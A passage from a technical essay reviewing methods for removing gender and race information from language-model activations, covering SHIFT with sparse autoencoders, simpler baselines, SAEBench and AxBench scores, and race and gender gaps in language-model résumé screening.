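| Trained on the balanced set (oracle) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

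Switching off 55 of the 67 latents raised accuracy on people who break the stereotype from about 25% to 85%, and retraining raised it to 91%. This is a large effect, given that a person chose which latents to switch off without seeing any female professors or male nurses from the dataset. With retraining, SHIFT matches the oracle on average accuracy, but it is still four points more accurate on people who fit the stereotype than on those who break it, and its worst-group accuracy is three points below the oracle's.

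Concept-bottleneck probing is the most interesting baseline because it needs neither an SAE nor gender labels. Marks and colleagues chose 20 words about the two jobs, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and computed Pythia-70M's activation for each. After subtracting the average of the 20 vectors, they measured the cosine similarity between each word's vector and the biography's activation. They then trained a linear classifier to predict occupation from those 20 similarities alone. A person therefore chooses which concepts the classifier can use, rather than which ones it should ignore, as in SHIFT. The method achieved most of SHIFT's improvement. Some bias remained, perhaps because the model's vector for "nurse" itself contains a female component.

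For the neuron baseline, Marks and colleagues used gender labels from the balanced set to pick 55 neurons, then replaced each neuron's activation with its average. The labels gave this baseline an unfair advantage over SHIFT, but it still did much worse.

The worst-group figure for latents chosen with gender labels, 62.9%, is inconsistent with the other two figures if the four groups are the same size. The two groups that break the stereotype would average 84.2%, so if one were at 62.9%, the other would have to be at 105.5%. It is even less possible for the worst group to be one that fits the stereotype. The figure may be a misprint or come from a separate evaluation, so it isn't reliable evidence that human judgement beats gender labels.

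### Most of the signal is in a few words

Gender appears in these biographies mostly through first names and the words "she", "he", "her" and "his". Many of the latents that SHIFT switched off detect such words, so the experiment may not have needed latents from deep inside the model.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with SAEs at different places in Pythia-70M. Layers are numbered from zero, so the classifier reads layer 4. "Standard" SAEs are the type that Marks and colleagues used. TopK SAEs, a newer type, keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token.

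| SAEs used | Accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Standard, embedding and layers 0–4 (16 SAEs) | 88% |
| Standard, embedding only | 86% |
| Standard, layers 0–4 | 84% |
| Standard, layers 3–4 | 81% |
| Standard, layers 3–4, main stream only | 79% |
| TopK, layer 4, main stream only (one SAE) | 90% |

The SAE on the embedding alone achieves nearly everything that all 16 SAEs do together. The embedding is the vector the model looks up for each token before its first layer, so the vector for "she" is the same in every biography, whatever words surround it. Ablating a latent there is close to editing the vocabulary so that "she" and "he" look alike, and every later layer then works from the edited vectors.

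Ten of the 55 latents belong to the embedding SAE, and ablating them matters more than ablating the other 45, especially for worst-group accuracy. Ablating only those ten gives 85.6% accuracy on average and 72.3% for the worst group, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gives 84% on average but 58.5% for the worst group.

A simpler method is to delete the gendered words from the biographies and skip the SAE. With pronouns, possessives and gendered titles removed, a probe trained on the ambiguous set at layer 1 of Pythia-70M reaches 93.7% accuracy on average and 89.2% for its worst group, which is as good as SHIFT with retraining. With another model, a probe trained only on averaged token embeddings, which require no computation from the model beyond looking up a vector for each token, reached 92.7% after word deletion.

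The choice of layer 1 makes word deletion look somewhat better than it should. At layer 4, which SHIFT's classifier uses, word deletion gives only 86.5%. The ambiguous set doesn't show that layer 1 is better, so choosing it for its accuracy on the balanced set uses information that SHIFT did not use. A fair comparison would run both methods at both layers. But I think the basic criticism, that a short word list can match SHIFT on this task, still holds.

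This doesn't contradict the older finding that deleting names, pronouns and titles leaves plenty of bias across 28 occupations. The biographies of nurses and professors cover very different topics, so a classifier still has strong evidence of occupation without pronouns, and a remaining gender cue such as "husband" rarely changes its prediction. This makes the pair an easy test for any method that removes the obvious cues. Surgeons and physicians are much harder to tell apart, so even a weak gender cue can change the prediction.

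### Working as intended and beating simpler methods

SHIFT worked as intended in the nurse and professor experiment. This result is informative because the method could have failed. For example, the ablations could have left enough gender information for the retrained classifier to relearn the same rule.

The other question is whether SHIFT beats simpler methods, and on Bias in Bios it does not clearly do so. If SHIFT succeeds here because switching off pronoun latents amounts to deleting pronouns, its success gives little reason to expect it to work on tasks where deleting words fails. The result would then be weak evidence that SHIFT generalizes to other datasets better than word deletion does.

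The layer experiment is only weak evidence against this worry. SHIFT reached 84% without the embedding latents, and a single TopK SAE at layer 4 reached 90%, but a latent at layer 4 can also be little more than a pronoun detector. A better test would use an unwanted signal that no short list of words captures. Karvonen and colleagues also used Amazon reviews, where the two labels are the product's category and whether the review is positive. People express approval in many ways, so a comparison with word deletion on that dataset would be much more informative.

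### Larger models

Marks and colleagues also ran SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google roughly 30 times the size of Pythia-70M. Yin and colleagues report results for that model too, and extended the experiment to Gemma-2-9B, roughly 130 times the size of Pythia-70M. They compare SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso. It runs a sparse regression on occupation, then switches off the latents that a person picks out as gender latents. Each cell below gives occupation accuracy, gender match and worst-group accuracy, in percent.

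| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6 / 79.5 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 78.2 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 / 51.6 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 52.8 / 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 / 50.7 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 50.3 / 69.8 |
| Concept-bottleneck probing | 90.1 / 50.2 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 50.0 / 91.5 |
| "Linear probing" | 90.5 / 51.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 50.5 / 91.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 / 52.4 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 51.3 / 90.3 |
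| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 / 52.8 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 50.5 / 91.5 |
| Trained on the balanced set (oracle) | 95.1 / 50.2 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 50.0 / 90.5 |

Without retraining, SHIFT is far behind concept-bottleneck probing on both models. But concept-bottleneck probing always trains a new classifier on its 20 similarities, so the fair comparison is with the retrained version of SHIFT. That version has higher average accuracy, but its lead shrinks as the models grow, from 9.8 points on Pythia-70M to 4.1 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.3 on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-9B, concept-bottleneck probing also has higher worst-group accuracy. Using 20 well-chosen words therefore works about as well on the largest model as using an SAE and having a person inspect dozens of latents.

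The "linear probing" row gives results for a sparse probe that predicts occupation from SAE latents, with irrelevant latents set to zero. It does not test a linear probe on the model's activations, nor does it test INLP or LEACE. Its figures are probably rounded, because they are all multiples of half a point, unlike those for the other methods.

The gender column must measure how often the classifier's output matches gender, although the paper describes it as how well gender can be predicted from the predictor's representation, with values near 50% showing that little leaks. The Pythia-70M figures for the original classifier, concept-bottleneck probing and SHIFT are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who measured the match between output and gender. Under the paper's description, an oracle that uses unedited activations could hardly score 50%, since those activations contain gender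 in full. A value near 50% therefore shows only that the classifier doesn't rely on gender overall.

The identical figures also mean that the Pythia-70M rows aren't an independent replication of SHIFT. CircuitLasso itself reached 90.5% there, and 94.2% with retraining.

Yin and colleagues mainly claim that their method, CircuitLasso, is faster than SHIFT. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds, and SHIFT took 908. These times exclude the human work, which probably takes much longer than either method, and CircuitLasso only reduces the number of latents a person must review from 71 to 59.

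### What retraining contributes

On Gemma-2-2B, ablation alone removed nearly all dependence on gender, but occupation accuracy was only 72.8%. Retraining then raised it by 21 points. The group accuracies suggest that this gain does not mean retraining did most of the debiasing, or that ablation had destroyed most of the occupation information.

By the formulas above, accuracy averaged 71.2% across the two groups that break the stereotype. Since the worst group was at 43.7%, the other group that breaks the stereotype must have been at 98.7%. (The worst group can't be one that fits the stereotype, because its partner would then exceed 100%.) So the classifier recognised nearly all the female professors and fewer than half of the male nurses, or the other way round. Ablation probably pushed most outputs to the same side of the classifier's threshold, so that it called most people professors,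 or most people nurses, whatever their gender. Zeroing a latent that is usually active has this effect, as in the earlier example with the pronoun latent. Retraining moves the threshold back.

This arithmetic is approximate because the groups can't be exactly equal in size. For the retrained SHIFT classifier, the formulas give an average accuracy of 91.8% for people who break the stereotype, but an average can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy, which is reported as 92.4%. An error this small doesn't affect the comparison between 44% and 99%.

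Retraining could also change how the classifier weighs the remaining evidence. With the gender latents off, it can fit the ambiguous set better by relying on occupation, but also by using any gender information that remains. To separate this effect from that of the threshold, one could keep the classifier's original weights after ablation and refit only its constant term, or replace each latent with its average instead of zero. If either change brought accuracy close to 94%, the problem was the threshold; otherwise, the new weights matter too.

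The best evidence that retraining can't make up for a bad ablation comes from an experiment with deliberately damaged SAEs. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) cut the SAEs for Pythia-70M from 32,768 latents to 4,096, so that many gender latents were missing. SHIFT then reached 80.5% on occupation with a gender match of 68.2%. After retraining, the figures were 80.0% and 68.8%. The classifier still had access to gender information, and retraining on the ambiguous set did not penalize using it.

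How much a classifier relies on gender after training on the ambiguous set depends on the model and the training settings, even when no information is removed. Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on Pythia-70M mostly learned gender, while probes on Gemma-2-2B mostly learned occupation. On balanced data, their Gemma probe for nurses and professors predicted occupation correctly 86% of the time and matched gender 64% of the time. With a large batch size, the gender match fell below 55%, so they had to reduce the batch size to get a probe biased enough to test debiasing on.

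The original classifier in Yin and colleagues' results for the same model was much more biased, with a gender match of 79.5%. On Gemma-2-2B, training the probe differently might therefore be enough to remove much of its reliance on gender. A paper that retrains after ablation should also retrain without ablation, using the same settings, because some of the improvement could otherwise come from a change in batch size or learning rate.

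### SAEs trained on biography-like text

Muhamed and colleagues damaged those SAEs to test a remedy. An SAE trained on general text uses most of its latents for common concepts and can miss rarer ones that matter for a particular task. The researchers used five biographies as a query to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from the Pile, then continued training the SAEs on that text. This method needs no gender or occupation labels.

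The extra training helped the cut-down SAEs a great deal. It raised occupation accuracy from 80.5% to 89.6% and worst-group accuracy from 48.6% to 78.8%. Retraining the classifier brought them to 93.2% and 88.5%. Someone with only a small or poorly matched SAE could benefit a lot from training it further on a few million tokens of relevant text.

The case for specialising a full-size SAE is weaker. Muhamed and colleagues' main result is that worst-group accuracy rises 12.5 points, from 76.0% to 88.5%, when SHIFT uses the specialised SAEs. I doubt this number, partly because the methods of choosing latents may have differed. They say they used gender labels from the balanced set to rank latents, tried ablating between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best occupation accuracy on development data. But their figures for the ordinary SAEs are identical to those of Marks and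 colleagues, who chose 55 latents by human judgement, without such labels. If they took those figures from the earlier paper, only the specialised SAEs benefited from the labels and the search.

Second, the reported figures are inconsistent if the four groups are equal in size. Accuracy of 90.2% on occupation and a gender match of 53.4% would mean that people who break the stereotype average 86.8%, so the worst group can't be at 88.5%. After retraining, where the figures are consistent, the specialised SAEs lead by only 0.3 points on average and 0.5 for the worst group.

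### The missing comparison with LEACE and INLP

The four papers by Marks, Karvonen, Yin, Muhamed and their colleagues report no results for INLP or LEACE on the ambiguous set, although the first two cite both methods. Karvonen and colleagues give a fair reason, which is that they wanted to measure the quality of SAEs, not to improve on the best erasure methods. The nearest substitute is a test by Holstege and colleagues, without SAEs, on professors and people in other occupations, where gender and the label agreed for up to 90% of the training biographies. The most direct comparison between SAEs and linear erasure therefore seems to be missing, although it would take little compute on a model as small as Pythia-70M.

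Fitting LEACE on the ambiguous set would erase occupation along with gender, so it would be useful only as a check on the code. INLP would fail for a similar reason, because its first probe for gender would be the biased occupation classifier. An informative comparison would fit the erasure on other text. Two options mentioned earlier are the ambiguous set with names, pronouns and titles swapped, and general web text labelled by its pronouns. A third is biographies from the other 26 occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each. These biographies would cover subtler cues than swapping does, but they are extra data from the same source, which SHIFT does not need.

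The experiment should apply each version to the averaged activations that the classifier takes as input. This gives the same result as editing every token at that layer and then averaging, because LEACE and INLP are affine. SHIFT, word deletion and concept-bottleneck probing should run on the same biographies with the same training settings. The experiment should test every method without retraining, with only the constant refitted, and with full retraining. It should also include a classifier retrained with nothing removed. Several random seeds would show whether differences of one or two points exceed random variation, and reporting all four group accuracies would reveal shifted thresholds and misprints.

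I suspect LEACE fitted on swapped biographies would come close to SHIFT, because pronouns and titles carry most of the signal here and the swapped pairs differ only in those words. If so, the reason to use SAEs on this task would be to find a bias that nobody had suspected. If LEACE did clearly worse than SHIFT even when fitted on biographies from other occupations, that would be the first good evidence on this dataset that dictionary latents separate gender from occupation better than a labelled direction does.

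## What automated benchmarks show

SHIFT requires a person to read dozens of latents, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues turned the procedure into two scores that a program can compute in seconds from stored activations. Both scores rank SAEs against one another, not against LEACE or INLP, so a high score doesn't show that ablating latents works better than projecting out a direction.

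Other benchmarks compare SAEs with simpler methods, but they mostly test how well a method detects a concept in text or adds one to it, not how well it removes gender or race information.

### Spurious correlation removal

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on an ambiguous set, such as male professors and female nurses. A program picks the latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, without retraining it. The score is

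SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

The oracle is a classifier trained directly on occupation. A score of 0 means ablation didn't help, 1 means it did as well as the oracle, and a negative score means it lowered accuracy.

Marks and colleagues' figures for SHIFT on Pythia-70M give a score of 0.86. Ablation raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, which is 26.6 of the 31.1 points needed to match the oracle's 93.0%.

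SCR can be low even when ablation removes nearly all of a classifier's reliance on gender. On Yin and colleagues' figures for Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT without retraining scores 0.13, although the classifier's output matched gender 51.6% of the time. With retraining, it scores 0.96. The likely problem without retraining is a shifted classification threshold, which SCR does not distinguish from a failure to remove gender.

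The score is also sensitive to small changes when the biased classifier is already accurate. Suppose the oracle is right 95% of the time. Gaining one percentage point of accuracy then adds 0.03 to the score if the classifier starts at 62%, but 0.11 if it starts at 86%.

Karvonen and colleagues chose the latents with either a language-model judge or a gender probe. *SAEBench* adopted SCR but kept only the probe, to avoid the cost and possible biases of a judge, so its version needs gender labels. A projection fitted to the same labels would be a natural comparison, but the general baseline in *SAEBench* is principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using labels.

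Only four of SAEBench's eight SCR tests involve gender. These use pairs of occupations from Bias in Bios, such as surgeons and psychologists. The other four use pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where the unwanted signal is whether the review is positive. An SAE can therefore improve its average score without getting better at isolating gender.

### Debiasing that removed occupation

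On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues' classifiers relied mainly on occupation from the start, so removing gender could not improve them much. The researchers reversed the test by ablating latents for occupation and measuring improvement as the rise in how often the classifier's output matched gender. The table shows their best result with any SAE.

| Model and occupations | Output matches gender | Output matches occupation |
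|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 64% → 83% | 86% → 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 69% → 94% | 80% → 55% |

The two columns move in opposite directions because their percentages have a nearly constant sum on the balanced set. By the formulas in the previous section, that sum is 50% plus the accuracy on people who fit the stereotype. This accuracy is close to 100% for these classifiers before ablation, so the sum is about 150%.

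The reversed test is a reasonable way to rank SAEs, since a good SAE should separate the two concepts whichever one researchers remove. But it doesn't show how well SAEs remove gender, because the "debiased" Gemma classifiers depended on gender far more than the original ones did. Anyone who cites an SCR score should check which signal the ablation removed.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two labels that researchers can make correlated. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only one label with several classes. For each class, researchers train a probe that separates it from the others, and a program picks the latents that contribute most to that probe. It then ablates the latents for one class at a time and measures how much accuracy every probe loses:

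TPP = average loss for the targeted class − average loss for the other classes

If ablating the latents for attorneys lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 20 points and the other probes' accuracy by 4 points on average, attorneys contribute 0.16 to the score. SAEBench uses this version of the score. The 2024 version uses the largest changes instead of the averages, so the scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

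The classes in SAEBench are five occupations and five product categories. TPP therefore measures, for example, whether an SAE separates dentists from architects. Drawing conclusions about gender or race from these scores requires assuming that an SAE that does well on one kind of concept also does well on others.

Karvonen and colleagues found that an untrained, randomly initialised SAE scored fairly well on TPP when no language-model judge filtered the latents. They think this is because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once, while Gemma-2-2B's activations have only 2,304 entries. With so many random directions available, selecting those closest to a probe's weights can roughly reproduce the probe, in which case the score comes mostly from the probe's labels and little from the dictionary.

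Once training made the SAEs sparser, the scores with and without the judge largely agreed (correlation 0.88). But SAEBench also reports that, oddly, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of Pythia-1B scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. It cautions that probes on the random model were already less accurate, which makes the two sets of scores hard to compare.

### How different SAEs score

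SAEBench covers more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Its main results come from ablating 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the best SCR scores and standard SAEs the worst. SAEBench reports that hierarchical designs lead by 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption. This lead disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents occupations and demographics less clearly.

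Larger dictionaries usually did worse on SCR, except for Matryoshka SAEs. Scores also fell with size in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, which have up to a million latents. The decline mostly persisted when SAEBench varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500, so it doesn't seem to be due only to ablating a smaller share of a larger dictionary. SAEBench suggests that larger SAEs may split concepts into more pieces or absorb them into other latents. If so, removing the same attribute with a larger dictionary would require inspecting and ablating more latents.

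The absolute scores are modest. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SCR five times on each of four widely used SAEs and got these averages:

| Model and dictionary size | 10 latents | 50 latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
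| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Even the best setting closed only 41% of the gap to the oracle, compared with 86% for SHIFT on Pythia-70M. Shifted thresholds may account for much of the shortfall, and the averages include the Amazon tests. Still, the results don't show that ablating a few latents reliably debiases a classifier without retraining. Ablating more latents isn't a dependable remedy either, since going from 100 to 500 lowered the score on three of the four SAEs.

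### Do the scores measure SAE quality?

Chanin, who is also one of SAEBench's authors, tested the benchmark's scores in several ways and advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP.

To measure random noise, Chanin scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to distinguish them. The results below are for the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents.

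| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

At 50 latents, a difference between two SAEs' TPP scores can be distinguished from noise only if it is almost as large as the average score. SCR is less noisy, and repeated runs would make both scores more precise.

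A useful score should rise as an SAE learns. Chanin tested whether SCR and TPP do this by tracking four SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell during training. With 10 latents ablated, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs, by roughly 0.1 and 0.05 over the full run. Karvonen and colleagues had found that scores improved during training, but they trained on 200 million tokens and ablated at most 50 latents.

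Chanin also compared four variants of Matryoshka SAEs, each trained with three random seeds. On SCR with 5 or 10 latents, a different variant scored best for each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant only once would have picked one more or less by chance.

The most direct test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. This made it possible to measure how closely each SAE's decoder directions matched the true ones. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and calculated the rank correlation between that match and the benchmark scores:

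| Score | 10 latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, on concepts the SAEs had room to learn | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, on concepts they had no room for | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

SCR scores track SAE quality fairly well with 10 latents, but the correlation is negative (−0.31) with 50, and better SAEs also get lower scores with 500. SAEBench uses 20 latents, which falls between the setting that works fairly well and those with a negative correlation. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and its correlation with quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 on modified versions of the artificial data. TPP tracks quality best on concepts that the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn, where it should show no relationship.

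The fixed number of latents may explain part of SCR's failure. In these tests, a perfect dictionary represents the unwanted concept with one or two latents, so ablating 500 also removes hundreds of unrelated ones, including some that the classifier needs. A worse dictionary spreads the concept over more latents, so more of the 500 are relevant. If this explanation is right, the result is evidence against using SCR to rank SAEs, but not against ablation itself, because someone debiasing a real classifier can stop after two latents.

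SCR and TPP passed one test that other scores failed. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so each latent fired on the same text as before but had another latent's direction. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002 and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, while the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and probing accuracy on the latents barely changed. Ablation subtracts the decoder direction, so the shuffled SAE would be useless for removing gender even though a judge would find its latents just as interpretable.

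Researchers still cite spurious correlation removal (SCR) as evidence that SAEs are practically useful. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) report in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* that combining several SAEs can remove spurious correlations better than using a single SAE. Even if this gain is reliable, it doesn't establish whether a projection fitted to labelled data would do better than the ensemble.

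### Simple methods on AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with directions learned from labelled examples. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, they assembled 144 labelled training examples, half of them written by a language model to include the concept. They tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on two tasks.

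The detection task is to recognise whether a passage contains the concept. Some negative examples are deliberately hard, because they use a related word in a different sense. The score is the area under the ROC curve.

In the steering task, a method must make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. For methods that edit activations, Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and report results on the other half.

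| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

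The mean difference beats SAE latents on both tasks. On detection, however, about nine tenths of the gap comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the latent. When they used the training labels to find the best latent for each concept, instead of relying on the published descriptions, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a good detector, but the descriptions led to the wrong latent. Choosing gender latents by searching descriptions for "female" risks the same mistake.

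Word counts reached 0.914 without using the model's activations, which means many of these concepts must be easy to recognise from a few words. Gender was also easy to recognise this way in the biographies of nurses and professors. High detection scores here don't show that a method would find a concept that people express more subtly.

The probe and the mean difference detect concepts almost equally well, but the mean difference steers much better. This fits the earlier argument that a probe's weights are good for measuring a concept but poor for editing it. SAE latents steer better than the probe but worse than the mean difference, so the common summary that simple baselines beat SAEs does not hold for probe directions in steering.

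### Choosing better latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrates SAEs because it relies on poor descriptions of the latents. They matched latents to concepts using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fires predicts the tag. They kept the 50 best pairs in which the latent also had a measurable effect on the model's output.

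Steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents came close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues published, and matched it for several of the sites. Prompting was still better overall. The latents nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage".

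The comparison somewhat favors SAEs. The LoRA score comes from different concepts, and tags seem to be easier, since prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that they tuned the strength for each latent, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. But in AxBench, Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept, so tuning may explain less of the improvement than it seems to.

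Keeping only the 50 best matches matters more for anyone who wants to remove gender or race, because it selects topics that the SAE happens to represent well. Someone debiasing a hiring model has to remove race even if the SAE represents it poorly. The result shows that some SAE latents steer well, but not that there is one for any given attribute.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* also found that the choice of latents matters a great deal. Selecting latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token raised steering scores by 52.5% over the best previous selection method. The weak link between interpretability and steering reported earlier also depended on sparsity. The rank correlation was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and −0.22 for those with about 520, although the second figure is compatible with no relationship.

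### Probing with latents

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, is the main study of whether latents make better classifier inputs than the original activations. According to Chanin's summary, probes that used a few SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when labelled data were scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test data differed from the training data. A small set of meaningful inputs might have been expected to help in these conditions. Google DeepMind researchers reported a similar result in 2025 on a safety-related probing task.

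A leakage test that probes only the latents may miss gender information left in the activation, which would make a removal look more complete than it is.

The result is weaker evidence about removal, since an SAE could be worse than logistic regression at detecting gender and still separate gender cleanly from occupation.

### Comparing edits of equal strength

Two edits can differ in strength as well as direction, so a fair comparison has to hold some quantity equal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that the choice of quantity can change the result.

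Researchers took pairs of sentences that call for different next words, such as "is" and "are". For a fixed group of latents, they replaced the activations in one sentence with those from the other and checked whether the model now preferred the other sentence's word. They tested both the latent activations that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) normally computes and alternatives that reconstruct the model's activation at least as well. The alternatives gave an edit with a different direction and size, which they rescaled to match the original edit's strength.

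On 304 new tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the original edit switched the model's preference in 175. When Zhang and colleagues gave the alternative edit the same total size as the original, it failed in 11 of those 175 cases and succeeded in one new case. When they instead scaled it to change the model's next-token probabilities by the same overall amount, its outcomes all matched the original's.

In a small test on gender, the model had to choose between "himself" and "herself". Across the 24 cases where every way of matching strength was possible, equalising the size of the edit separately at each token gave the closest agreement. Equalising the change in probabilities came second, the reverse of the order on Llama. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that one way of matching strength is best everywhere.

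Zhang and colleagues compared edits within one SAE. The problem is at least as serious when comparing latents with linear directions, because ablating 50 latents and removing one direction can change an activation by very different amounts. A single score for each method could then reflect how strong each edit was. Varying the number of latents or directions and plotting the remaining leakage against the loss of task accuracy would be more informative. One method is clearly better only if it leaves less leakage at the same loss of accuracy.

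### From adding a concept to removing one

AxBench's steering scores don't directly show how well a method removes gender or race information. A method can add a concept using a single direction that influences the output, but to remove one it must address every way the model represents it. SAEBench uses ablation in SCR and TPP for this reason, noting that steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when many latents represent the concept. An SAE that splits gender over 50 latents could therefore do well at steering but badly at removal.

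Other differences between AxBench and concept removal favour SAEs for removal. AxBench penalises answers that lose fluency or ignore the instruction, which often happens when activations are pushed far in one direction. Removing a component usually requires a smaller change, and fluency doesn't matter for a classifier that reads activations, because it produces no text. AxBench also takes its negative examples from unrelated instructions, so it doesn't test mean differences on data with a strong correlation like the one between gender and occupation. A good latent may have the advantage on such data.

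RAVEL, another part of SAEBench, may be the benchmark closest to the question here because it includes gender and a supervised comparison. It uses facts about cities and Nobel laureates, including the laureates' gender. The task is to transfer one attribute from one entity to another without changing the rest, such as making the model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and at preserving the others.

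The two Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin tested on RAVEL scored about 0.70, while SAEBench reports 0.87 for a method that learns its own directions from labelled examples. Both approaches use labels to decide what to transfer, so much of the difference probably comes from the directions, but the supervised method also had more parameters and trained for ten passes over the data instead of two. Gender is only one of six attributes in the average, and transferring an attribute isn't the same as erasing it. Even so, these results suggest that when labels are available, learned directions can isolate an attribute better than the latents of a general-purpose SAE.

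## Race and gender in hiring, clinical and question-answering outputs

In most of the experiments so far, a separate classifier made predictions from the model's activations, and researchers could retrain that classifier after an edit. Many systems instead use the language model itself to make decisions, such as whether to interview an applicant. An edit must then work while the model is running, with its later layers fixed, and leave the model able to read a résumé and give a sensible answer.

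### Résumé screening with realistic context

Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview applicants for information technology jobs. They varied the names on 111 real résumés to signal race and gender, then compared interview rates. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, which ranged from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The main results are averages over the four instructions.

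With little other context, these instructions seemed to work, and the racial gap stayed at about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. With text from Meta's page, gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest average gap was 12 points, and some individual instructions gave gaps of up to 15.

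All of these gaps favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gaps, but they were about as large after that language was deleted.

Differences in acceptance rates may partly explain the contrast between the two settings. In the simple setting, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, which leaves little room for a gap. Mistral accepted only 40% in the realistic setting.

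Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta setting, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so checking for bias requires swapping the names as well as reading the explanations. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker, but listed the applicant's military background as a concern both times.

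### Setting race and gender to a midpoint

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks used a version of affine concept editing. They computed the directions from an existing set of synthetic decision scenarios, so the résumés also tested whether the edit transfers to new text. They carried out these steps at every layer, for race and for gender:

1. Average the activations over all tokens for each group, and subtract one average from the other.
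2. Divide each entry of this difference by the standard deviation of that entry, and scale the result to length one.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups' average components along this direction.
4. While the model runs, set the component to that midpoint at every token.

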